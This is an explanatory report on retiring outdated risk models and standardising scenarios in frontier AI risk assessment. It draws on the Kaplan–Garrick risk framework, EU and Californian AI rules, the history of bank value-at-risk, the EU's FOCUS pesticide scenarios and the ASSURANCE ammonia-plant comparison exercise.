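# Retiring outdated risk models and standardising scenarios in frontier AI risk assessment

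## What a risk model is and when it is out of date

A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The first large-scale example was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Its analysts did not have a series of past reactor disasters from which to calculate a probability, so they broke a disaster into smaller failures, such as a burst pipe or a pump that does not start, put a probability on each, and worked out how the failures could combine. Aerospace and chemical companies later adopted the same methods, and regulators in many high-risk industries now require companies to estimate their risks.

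Governments and researchers also want risk models for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The harms that concern them include biological attacks and large cyberattacks that an AI system makes easier, and people losing control of the AI system. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so analysts have no record of outcomes to check their estimates against. The technology also changes within months, and attackers and defenders change their behaviour with it. A risk model for frontier AI can therefore go out of date quickly and still be hard to prove wrong, which makes it difficult to decide whether to keep relying on it.

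### Three questions and a sum

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), and *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) still starts from it. Kaplan and Garrick first distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of danger. Risk also includes the chance that the danger causes actual damage, which depends on the safeguards. The ocean is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat and someone on a liner, but the risk is much greater in the rowboat.

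A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers make up a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the list as a whole:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

A scenario here is a specified sequence of events from hazard to harm. For a deliberate attack, it includes who acts, with what, against which defences and over what period. In practice, each listed scenario stands for a family of similar ones ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes). The families must not overlap, or the analyst counts the same event twice.

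Analysts often boil the list down to one number, the expected harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual version for a single scenario: probability multiplied by damage. For AI, Jackson and colleagues describe a method from the risk-management organisation SaferAI that splits the probability into two parts, how often someone starts the sequence and how often it then runs to the end. Adding up over the scenarios gives:

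expected harm = Σ (frequency of attempts × probability that the sequence completes × harm if it does)

A hypothetical hospital group worries that criminals might use an AI system to attack its computers, and its analyst lists two scenarios.

| Scenario | Attempts per year | Completion rate without AI | Completion rate with AI | Harm per success | Expected harm per year without AI | Expected harm per year with AI |
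|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals lock the billing system | 20 | 5% | 8% | $2 million | $2.0 million | $3.2 million |
| Criminals shut down clinical systems | 2 | 1% | 3% | $150 million | $3.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Total | | | | | $5.0 million | $12.2 million |

Access to the AI system increases expected harm by $7.2 million a year, the difference between the totals. This increase is called the uplift, and most of it comes from the rarer attack.

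Kaplan and Garrick called this kind of sum, "probability times consequence", misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. Billing attacks that succeeded four or five times a year would have about the same expected harm as a clinical shutdown once in 17 years, but few hospital boards would see those as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows, for every level of damage, how often harm at least that bad occurs. In the example, the frequency of harm of $150 million or more rises from once in 50 years to once in about 17. Because the analyst does not know these frequencies, they drew a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence. The expected-harm sum is still useful for comparing scenarios, as long as nobody treats it as the whole risk.

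### Wrong parameters, wrong structure, missing scenarios

The $12.2 million figure could be wrong because an input is wrong. If AI-assisted attacks on clinical systems complete 6% of the time rather than 3%, the expected harm from them doubles to $18 million. The part of such a mistake that comes from having too little data usually shrinks as more data is collected. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical term "estimation error" for this part.

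A fault in the structure is worse, because the answer can be badly wrong even when every input is right. Suppose the analyst reached the 3% by multiplying the shares of attackers who can complete each step of the clinical attack with the AI system's help: 30% can break in, 25% can avoid detection and 40% can disable the backups. Multiplying is correct only if these skills are independent. If one AI system supplies all three, the same attackers will tend to have all of them. At the extreme, everyone who can avoid detection can also do the other two steps, so 25% of attacks succeed and the expected harm from this scenario is $75 million a year instead of $9 million.

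Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Correcting this is laborious because someone must estimate the correlation between each pair of parameters, and a model with five parameters has ten pairs, while one with ten has forty-five. Touzet and colleagues give another example of wrong structure: an analyst who treats phishing attempts as repeated rolls of the same die will underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. Adding more data to the same equations does not remove this sort of error.

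Critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued that any list of accident scenarios is finite, and that the unlisted accidents were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any list is finite, but denied that this counted against reactors in particular, since every alternative to a reactor also has unlisted scenarios. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the one piece of evidence that is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet.

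That evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. If unlisted events occur at a rate of φ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). An analyst who starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, and then sees no events for T years, ends up with an expected rate of 1/T. After a thousand reactor-years, that is one event per thousand years of operation. After six months of a new AI system, it is two a year. The second figure is not credible, because six months without an event is very little evidence and the figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. The "other" line is therefore sensible for a mature technology but much less useful for frontier AI. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current AI estimates may amount to lower bounds, and that the field has no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

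### Uncertain, inadequate or superseded

People who call a risk model bad may mean that it is uncertain, inadequate or superseded. An uncertain model gives a wide range of answers because knowledge is poor, which is not a defect if the range accurately reflects that uncertainty. An inadequate model is not good enough for a stated use. A model is superseded if evidence has refuted an assumption it depends on, or if a better model exists for the same purpose.

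Whether a risk model is out of date doesn't depend on how uncertain its estimates are. The hospital's analyst might put the completion rate for clinical attacks anywhere between 0.5% and 15%, and that very uncertain estimate may still be the best anyone has. A colleague might offer a range of 2.9% to 3.1% by assuming that staff can always restore the systems from backup. Once criminals have wiped the backups at a similar hospital, that assumption no longer holds, and the colleague's risk model is out of date despite its narrow range.

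Whether a risk model is adequate depends on the decision it informs. Suppose the hospital can afford one safeguard. Staff training would halve the completion rate of billing attacks and save $1.6 million a year, while better network monitoring would halve the rate for clinical attacks and save $4.5 million. Monitoring remains the better buy unless the true completion rate for clinical attacks is below about 1.1%, so the analyst's 3% could be nearly three times too high without changing the choice. But suppose a regulator caps expected harm at $15 million a year. The analyst's estimate of $12.2 million is under the cap, but if the completion rate for clinical attacks is 4%, the total is $15.2 million and the hospital is over the limit. Omitting a scenario worth $3 million a year would also hide a breach of the cap, though including it would not change the ranking of the two safeguards.

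Jackson and colleagues reach the same view from their workshop with 22 experts. Setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while lower bounds or a rough sense of direction are often enough for ranking safeguards, so a risk model that is adequate for one use can be inadequate for the other. Validation, which tests whether a risk model is good enough for a stated use, therefore has to start from that use. It is especially hard when the event being modelled has never happened.

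It is easier to tell that a risk model has been superseded if someone has written down its assumptions. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that one failed assumption about an AI system's behaviour or its safeguards may invalidate an entire safety assessment, and that AI assessors often leave such assumptions undocumented. The workshop's experts favoured tracking each assumption along with its evidence and the confidence it deserves, in effect an assumptions register. They generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a newly documented attack campaign, should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed calendar was not enough. People can still use a risk model after noticing that it is superseded. Preventing this requires a withdrawal, which is a formal decision, made by someone with the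 authority to do so, that the risk model may no longer be used to support a given kind of decision.

### Capability is a source of risk

Most published testing of frontier AI measures capability, such as how many hacking exercises an AI system can finish. Touzet and colleagues argue that these scores should not be treated as risk estimates, because a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. In the hospital example, hacking skill affects the completion rates, but expected harm also depends on how many criminals try, which systems they attack and how well the hospital has defended them. If attempts fell by nine tenths because criminals turned to other targets, expected harm would also fall by nine tenths, but the AI system's score would stay the same.

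To convert a score into a completion rate, experts in the SaferAI method estimate how an attacker's chances at a given stage would change if an AI system reached that score. This structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts is called expert elicitation, and it adds its own uncertainties.

### What current rules require

The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter covers the most advanced AI models, which the EU's AI Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can sign it to show compliance with the Act, although Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

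Signatories to the Code agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2), model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3), and estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, but names no method. The Code also doesn't require the estimate to take a particular form, so either a probability distribution or the word "moderate" is acceptable. Its treatment of capability is slightly inconsistent. An appendix lists capabilities among the sources of risk, along with others such as the number of users and the balance between attack and defence. Yet where developers sort a risk into tiers to decide whether it is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires them to define those tiers by capability and makes risk estimates optional.

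American state law relies largely on disclosure. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the state's SB 53 passed in 2025, described it as a very light-touch bill that relies on transparency. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among many other things, how the developer uses outside assessors and how it revisits the framework. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results in a transparency report for each new frontier model. On method, the bill digest at CalMatters mentions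 only that developers must describe how they approach national and international standards and industry best practice. Jackson and colleagues write that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to set up and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents. None of these duties in Brussels, California or New York specifies how to calculate a risk.

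The EU Code comes close to a rule about outdated assessments. Developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing an AI model would no longer hold, and must update their report if one of those conditions occurs or if the assessment turns out to be materially inaccurate. But this duty applies to the report on a particular AI model. The Code has no procedure for withdrawing a risk model that several such reports, perhaps from several companies, might depend on. This leaves open when a risk model should stop being used and who should decide.

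Each developer chooses its own scenarios and need only make their number and detail "appropriate". Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same assessment of risk. Even if that is right, it helps only once they have agreed on which scenarios to analyse. Two companies that analyse different attacks can both do careful work and still produce figures that nobody can compare. An outside body could set standard scenarios that every assessor must analyse. This would make the results comparable, but every assessor might then overlook the same danger.

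## Regulatory histories: risk models kept in use after their faults were known

Bank supervisors and European pesticide regulators have each had to decide what to do about a risk model after evidence showed it was faulty. The evidence against the banking model came from the 2008 financial crisis, and the EU plans to let some banks rely on the old calculation until the end of 2029. Researchers published the evidence against the pesticide model in 2012, but the official scenarios in 2026 were still those from 2001.

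### Value-at-risk in bank regulation

A bank that trades shares, bonds and derivatives loses money when prices move against it. Regulators therefore require it to hold capital, which is money from its owners that can absorb losses before depositors suffer. To set the amount, someone has to estimate how large the trading losses could be.

Value-at-risk is one such estimate. One-day value-at-risk at a 99% confidence level is the smallest amount that losses stay within on at least 99% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. If a bank estimates both from 200 past trading days, expected shortfall is the average loss on the two worst days, and value-at-risk is the loss on the third-worst day.

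| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on third-worst day | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss on second-worst day | $11 million | $40 million |
| Loss on worst day | $13 million | $160 million |
| Value-at-risk (99%) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall (99%) | $12 million | $100 million |

The two portfolios have the same value-at-risk, but B's expected shortfall is more than eight times A's. B might belong to a trader who sells insurance against market crashes, earning a little on most days and losing a great deal on a few. If the bank must hold three times its value-at-risk, it holds $30 million against either portfolio. That is over twice A's worst loss and less than a fifth of B's. The bank could also replace A with B without having to hold more.

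McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014), in *Basel III C*, trace the popularity of value-at-risk to 1994, when J.P. Morgan released a method for calculating it from past prices. Two years later, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adopted the Market Risk Amendment. The Committee agrees international standards, which its members then write into their own law. The amendment let banks calculate their capital requirements using either the Committee's standard charges or, with their supervisor's approval, their own risk models. The Committee allowed this because banks' methods had improved quickly and it did not want its rules to hold them back. Banks had a reason to use their own models, which usually produced lower requirements.

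*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) explains that, under these rules, required capital rises with the risk a bank reports, multiplied by three. Supervisors use the Basel backtest to check how often losses exceed the bank's estimate, and can increase the requirement by up to a third if this happens too often.

Value-at-risk by definition ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold, so this fault was visible from the start. The crisis showed how much it could matter. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) attributes the later reform to weaknesses that the crisis revealed in the rules, which had left banks with too little capital to absorb trading losses. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk measure, calculated from a period of market stress, as a stopgap. In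 2012 it proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall, and in January 2016 it adopted a new standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Central bank governors then asked for a review of technical problems with the calibration, and the Committee published the final version in January 2019. Its members agreed to apply the standard from 2022, then postponed this to 2023 because of the pandemic.

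Most of the largest financial centres missed that date too. By mid-2024 Canada and Japan had introduced the standard. The UK expects to apply the standardised part from 2027 and the part for banks' own risk models from 2028. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 that departs from the Basel text and has no start date.

The EU wrote the standard into law in 2024, to apply from January 2025, and then postponed it twice, to January 2027. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) expected banks to keep using their older risk models in the meantime. The Commission had no power to postpone again, so in June 2026 it adopted an act that would soften the rules for three years. Its main tool is a multiplier for any bank whose requirement would rise:

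requirement = new calculation × (old calculation ÷ new calculation) = old calculation

A bank that needs €100 million under the old rules and €130 million under the new ones would apply a multiplier of 0.77 and hold €100 million. According to further guidance from the EBA (2026), a bank's permission to use its old risk model expires automatically unless the bank qualifies for the multiplier and gives notice that it wants to continue. The EU has therefore arranged to withdraw the old risk models but would exempt banks that would otherwise have to hold more capital.

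The act was not yet in force in August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council had three months from June to object and could ask for three more, according to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission intends to propose further legislation in early 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations*. The content of the reforms is still unsettled. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission would probably drop one of the concessions.

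Even where the new standard applies, expected shortfall may not replace value-at-risk. Only banks that use their own risk models, under the internal models approach (IMA), calculate it, and the others apply a standardised formula. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already under the new rules, both chose the formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The June relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). Risk managers expect the reforms under discussion to increase the use of these models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

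One obstacle is a test that compares the profits and losses implied by a bank's risk model with those of the trading desk. Desks have failed it even when the risk model may not have been at fault, and the Commission's act would make the result advisory until the end of 2029. The EU would thus relax a validation requirement while keeping the older calculation in use for longer.

### Pesticides in surface water

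Before the EU approves a pesticide, regulators need to know how much of it will reach streams and ditches. They usually have no field data at that stage, so they rely on predictions from models and scenarios published in 2001 by a working group, the Forum for the Co-ordination of Pesticide Fate Models and their Use (FOCUS). ESDAC's *Surface Water*, the official page for the approved versions, describes ten standard scenarios, each combining weather, soil, crops and water bodies. The designers fixed as many inputs as possible so that the result would depend little on who ran the calculation.

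The assessment has four steps. Step 1 assumes an extreme worst case, and step 2 allows for factors such as region and the pesticide's breakdown. Step 3 runs the ten scenarios through detailed simulations of drainage, runoff and spray drift. Step 4 adds protective measures, such as unsprayed strips beside the water. A pesticide that fails an early step can still pass a later one, so the later steps matter most. Knäbel, Stehle and colleagues (2012), in *Regulatory FOCUS Surface Water Models Fail to Predict Insecticide Concentrations*, looked up 29 insecticides and found that regulators had based their risk estimates for 24 of them on step 3 or 4.

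Knäbel and colleagues collected 122 insecticide concentrations, 77 in water and 45 in sediment, from 22 field studies in Europe, the Americas and South Africa. They ran the FOCUS calculations for the crops and conditions of each study and compared the highest predicted concentration with the measured one. The FOCUS group had suggested that real concentrations should exceed no more than 10% of predictions.

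| Calculation | Predictions below the measured level, water | Predictions below the measured level, sediment |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4% | 0% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 13% |
| Step 3 | 23% | 42% |
| Step 4 | 31% | 49% |
| Step 3 with actual field conditions | 43% | 78% |

The last row is the most damaging to FOCUS. When Knäbel and colleagues replaced the standard inputs with the actual weather, application rates and stream dimensions wherever the field studies reported them, the predictions were too low more often. Better inputs should have helped if poor ones had caused the errors, so this result suggests that the pessimistic standard inputs had been hiding a fault in the model's structure. The paper identifies some possible faults. For example, the runoff simulation produces daily totals, which FOCUS converts to hourly values by assuming a peak of 2 mm an hour. It therefore spreads 16 mm of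 runoff over eight hours, even if most of it reached the stream in one.

Farmers who sprayed the strips they were meant to leave unsprayed could explain some of the high measurements. Step 3 assumes no such strips, and 23% of its predictions for water were still too low, so Knäbel and colleagues concluded that spraying the strips could account for at most the eight-percentage-point difference between steps 3 and 4. They could not rule out that farmers had applied too much pesticide.

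Later comparisons used more data. *Fungicide Field Concentrations Exceed FOCUS Surface Water Predictions* (Knäbel, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) added 417 fungicide measurements from 56 studies and drew a published comment and a reply. The thesis *Evaluation of Exposure Modelling Strategies* (Knäbel, 2016), which also covers 466 insecticide measurements, reports that predictions were too low for up to a third of the measured concentrations. *Aquatic Exposure Predictions of Insecticide Field Concentrations Using a Multimedia Mass-Balance Model* (Knäbel, Scheringer and Schulz, 2016) found that a simpler model predicted the 466 insecticide measurements better than FOCUS did, and that its predictions were more cautious.

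FOCUS did better in a recent test. In *Confronting pesticide exposure predictions from different models to observations*, Scharlach, Boström and colleagues (2026) used samples taken after rain in 2018 and 2019 from 124 sections of German streams. For each of 36 pesticides, they compared the average prediction with the 90th percentile of the measurements, the level that only a tenth of them exceed. Step 3 was too low for one pesticide. When they compared the highest prediction with the highest measurement, it was too low for six.

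Scharlach and colleagues suggest that the earlier results looked worse partly because Knäbel's team pooled studies from countries with different farming practices and measurement methods. This cannot fully explain the difference, because step 3 was too low for eight of the 24 EU water measurements in the 2012 data, a higher share than in the full set. The benchmark also matters, because a prediction can be above the 90th percentile for a pesticide and still be below some of the individual peaks, which Knäbel and colleagues counted. Whether step 3 is cautious enough depends on which concentrations it is supposed to cover. On either approach, step 3 is poor at telling high concentrations from low ones, since neither team found a statistically significant relationship between its predictions and the measurements.

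The regulatory response was slow and limited. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) raised the need for a "repair action" in 2014, the Commission requested one in October 2016, and Adriaanse, Boivin and colleagues published the result in June 2020 as *Scientific report of EFSA on the ‘repair action’*. They extended the simulated period from 12 or 16 months to 20 years and revised the treatment of spraying dates, drift and runoff. The Commission did not ask for a comparison with field measurements. The repaired scenarios give yearly peaks in the same range as before, though the results vary less with the date of spraying.

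Adriaanse and colleagues acknowledged that neither the old nor the repaired scenarios give cautious estimates for sediment, and they recommended a second set of scenarios for it. They noted that the 2001 scenarios were designed to represent a year with middling drainage and runoff, but that a level near the 90th percentile would better fit the FOCUS group's original intention. They left that choice to the officials who manage the risk. As of May 2026, ESDAC still described the 2001 scenarios and listed no repaired version, and the general guidance had last been updated in May 2015.

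### Testing the explanations for delay

Both cases are well known because the risk models failed, so they cannot show how often regulators keep faulty risk models. They leave out the models that regulators replaced promptly and the ones that critics attacked without good reason. Adding similar examples, such as the RCP8.5 climate scenario, would not solve this problem. Case histories also cannot separate causes that operate at the same time, but the dates and stated reasons can still be evidence against some explanations.

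One common explanation is that regulators had no agreed replacement. This fits banking only until January 2019, when the Basel Committee published its final text. It fits pesticides better. Simpler models have done well in tests, but the one Scharlach and colleagues favoured, a single equation developed in Sweden, does not predict concentrations in sediment or how concentrations change over time. Regulators need both. However, EFSA's own repaired version has existed since 2020.

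The best-documented reason for the EU's delay since 2019 is comparability with competitors. The Commission justified both postponements and the multiplier by the need for a level playing field, mainly with the US. Each jurisdiction that waits gives the others a reason to wait. For pesticides, the Norwegian Food Safety Authority's *Godkjenning av plantevernmidler i Norge* (2023) similarly recommended keeping the 2001 scenarios to stay in line with Nordic and Baltic countries. Comparability with a regulator's own past decisions may also matter, but it is harder to document in either case.

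The Norwegian authority also wanted to save time and resources, which is direct evidence that the effort of changing models is part of the reason for delay. But delay also creates work, because banks that use the EU's multiplier must run both the old and new calculations and update the multiplier every quarter. Legal certainty is a weaker explanation. The Commission cites it as a reason for making the relief last three years, but it had already given banks three successive start dates, which must have made planning harder.

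The burden of proof can also favour whatever is already in use. In its 2009 report *Science and Decisions*, the US National Research Council advised the Environmental Protection Agency to replace a default assumption when an alternative is clearly superior. This standard protects against weak or self-serving alternatives, but it also keeps a default in use after evidence has refuted it if nobody yet has a better alternative.

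A proposed replacement can also face a stricter standard of proof than existing models did. FedFin, a consultancy that favours improving banks' risk models rather than restricting them, objected that expected shortfall had "never been tested". Yet the FOCUS scenarios had entered use on thin evidence. According to Knäbel and colleagues, the working group had declared generally good agreement between its predictions and measured runoff and drainage, but had not quantified it.

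The last possible explanation for why faulty risk models stay in use is incentives. A bank that reports a low risk can hold less capital immediately, while any penalty comes later and only if its losses exceed the estimate. Sizova collected the revisions that 17 banks in the US, Canada and Europe reported making to their risk models between 2002 and 2019. Banks that had underestimated their risk more often were less likely to report switching to a risk model that required more capital. After the US tightened its rules in 2013, the affected banks reported 35% less risk, and underreporting rose by 50%. The sample is small and relies on what banks chose to disclose, but the result is the opposite of what a working penalty should produce. It also matters for who should decide when to withdraw a risk model, because if that depends on the owner coming forward, withdrawal is least likely where the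 model makes the owner's risk look low.

### The case for keeping a flawed risk model

A regulator can correct a known bias without discarding the risk model. Knäbel and colleagues recommended that regulators either go back to step 1 or multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 by about ten. In their data, predictions for water were more than ten times too low in 4% of cases at step 3 and 6.5% at step 4, so multiplying by ten would have brought both steps within the 10% limit.

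However, the correction would have led regulators to refuse some pesticides that do little harm, because the typical step 3 prediction for water was already more than ten times too high and would have become over a hundred times too high. Applying a single factor also does not make a risk model better at distinguishing dangerous cases from safe ones. The factor helps only if someone applies it, and EFSA's repair, which left the predictions in roughly the same range, did not supply the missing factor of ten. For frontier AI, the approach has a more basic problem, since there are no outcomes from which to measure the bias.

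The other argument for keeping a flawed risk model is that having none could be worse, but both fields had a cruder calculation available. Without the rest of FOCUS, European regulators could still have used step 1 to estimate how much pesticide reaches the water, instead of approving pesticides with no estimate or approving none. Step 1's estimate was too low for only 4% of the water measurements, though Scharlach and colleagues found it more than a hundred times too high for 26 of their 36 pesticides. Bank supervisors could have moved every bank to the standardised formula. FedFin objects that such formulas make all banks respond to a shock in the same way at the same time, which could deepen a crisis. A regulator with a cautious fallback ready can withdraw a faulty risk model before its replacement is finished, and the cost of the fallback gives companies a reason to help finish the replacement.

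## Comparison exercises: the same plant, different teams, different risks

Europe's pesticide scenarios leave analysts few choices, but in many other fields analysts choose most of the inputs themselves. In a comparison exercise, several teams independently assess the same case, and an organiser compares their results to measure how much the analysts' choices matter.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a comparison exercise with eleven teams from 1988 to 1990. According to the Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988), the case was an ammonia storage site with a 15,000-ton refrigerated tank, and one aim was to estimate the overall uncertainty in risk analysis. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the results differed very widely, but that the exercise could not show in enough detail where the differences came from.

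A successor project, also called ASSURANCE, tried to do so between May 1998 and April 2001. It is the closest to a controlled test of how scenario assumptions cause disagreement, because the organisers first let the teams make their own assumptions and then fixed some of them.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The final report is *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). The seven teams came from six European countries and included a regulator, consultants, research institutes and a university. They assessed a real plant that stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. Ammonia is a toxic gas that companies store as a liquid, either cooled or under pressure. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for trucks. The organisers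 invented the surroundings and the weather to hide the plant's identity.

The teams began by reading the plant's documents, visiting it once and sending in questions. Each team then decided for itself what could go wrong. No two used exactly the same method. Some worked backwards from a release of ammonia to its possible causes, some worked forwards from faults in individual parts, and others relied on checklists. Every team found the most severe accidents, but each also had scenarios that others lacked. To make their results comparable, they agreed on 11 reference scenarios that every team would analyse alongside its own.

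In the next phase, six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh used a deterministic approach, counting how many independent failures an accident would require without estimating their probability. The teams also calculated how far the gas would spread. After comparing the results at a workshop, the organisers fixed some assumptions, such as the length of each pipe, and the teams recalculated.

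The table shows seven of the 11 scenarios. The hazard distance is how far from the release the air still contains 6,200 parts per million of ammonia, enough to kill about 1% of people exposed for half an hour. The distances are for light winds and stable air, which disperse the gas slowly.

| Scenario | Highest frequency ÷ lowest, teams' own assumptions | Highest frequency ÷ lowest, some assumptions fixed | Hazard distance, lowest to highest |
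|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm ruptures or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 | 200–680 m |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 | 80–3,466 m |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 | 400–1,275 m |
| Ship unloading arm ruptures or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 | 118–2,300 m |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 | 65–10,000 m |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 | 320–2,200 m |
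| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 | 250–4,755 m |

Even after the recalculation, one team expected the truck unloading arm to fail about once in 480 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years. These estimates differ by a factor of 14,000, which is the most extreme result. Across all 11 scenarios, the median ratio between the highest and lowest estimates was 44 for frequency and 10 for distance.

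### Where the frequencies came from

The 10-inch pipe shows most clearly how an unstated assumption can produce a huge disagreement. Analysts usually estimate how often a pipe will rupture by multiplying a failure rate per metre by the pipe's length and by the share of the year in which it is in use. One team considered 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year. Another considered 800 metres, in use all year:

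10⁻⁷ × 100 × (20 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ ruptures a year

8.8 × 10⁻⁸ × 800 × 1 ≈ 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year

The second answer is about 3,000 times the first, although the two teams used nearly the same failure rate per metre. The reference scenario gave the pipe's tag number and position in the plant, but not how much of the pipe to count or how often it carried ammonia.

The organisers then told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe, in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the ratio fell from 20,000 to 6. These assumptions explain only part of the drop, because the team with the highest estimate had already used them. Its estimate was high because it expected outside damage, such as a collision, to cause most ruptures. That estimate still fell by a factor of nearly 90, so the team must have changed something else, perhaps after seeing the other teams' results at the workshop. But the other four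 teams that analysed this pipe did have to change their inputs, and the ratio among them fell from about 8,500 to just over 2.

Giving every team the same assumption narrowed the range of estimates much less when the teams already roughly agreed on it. For the ship unloading arm, the organisers set the number of deliveries at eight a year. The teams had already assumed between five and eight, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 615 afterwards. They disagreed mainly about which causes of failure to include and which failure data to use.

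The truck unloading arm had the same problem. One team divided the failure into four events: the arm breaks, the truck moves off while still connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the arm badly. Published failure data covered only the first event, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Without this team, the ratio would have been 40 instead of 14,000. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but the scenario included "disconnection", which a truck driving off could plausibly cause, so the other teams may have left out a real cause of failure. The exercise had no record of actual failures, so it could not show whether the estimate was too high.

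Teams could also take different numbers from the same source. Two teams used the same data for the refrigerated tank, but one took a rupture rate 50 times the other's. The tank had a concrete wall around it. The team with the higher rate classed it as a tank with a protective outer shell, and the other classed it as a full-containment tank, which is a safer design.

The truck's tank is the only scenario in the table where the disagreement grew, with one team's estimate rising from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year. This may have been a mistake, since the team's original failure rate and the agreed 15 hours of exposure a year give only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Such mistakes also contribute to the variation between teams.

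A team's own error range may understate how far its estimate differs from those of other teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates.

### Naming a scenario is not specifying it

One reference scenario was "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some teams took this to mean that the tank vanished and released all its contents into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed but the concrete wall held the liquid, so that ammonia escaped only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed 40% of the roof broke. The hazard distances ranged from 250 metres to nearly 5 kilometres, and Lauridsen and colleagues identify the different definitions as the main cause of this variation.

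All these teams analysed a scenario with the same name, but the name only identified the event. A specification must also fix every condition that could substantially change the answer, and those conditions depend on the calculation. The reference scenarios came from the list of the deterministic team, which did not need to know how much pipe could rupture because it was not calculating a frequency. The wording was therefore inadequate for the six teams that were calculating frequencies.

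*EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues) notes that the organisers took care to specify the reference scenarios well, but major differences remained. Some teams misunderstood the plant or the scenarios, and teams also assumed different release durations. For a rupture of the 8-inch supply pipe, for example, the estimated release was 3 tonnes in one analysis and 85 tonnes in another.

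The final report rates 12 sources of uncertainty by their importance to the calculated risk. Only "Definition of the scenario" has the top rating of five stars. The failure rates of loading arms and pressurised tanks have four stars, as does the type of model chosen for how the gas spreads. The coordinators based these ratings on judgement, not measurement, and warn that the ratings will not hold for every plant.

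Better definitions would not have removed all the disagreement. When a ship's tank ruptures, some of the ammonia dissolves in the water and the rest evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, because scientists did not yet understand such releases well. This accounted for much of the variation in hazard distance, which ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. If an organiser had told every team to assume 30%, the results would have been closer together, but no one would have understood the releases any better.

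### Agreement on the ranking

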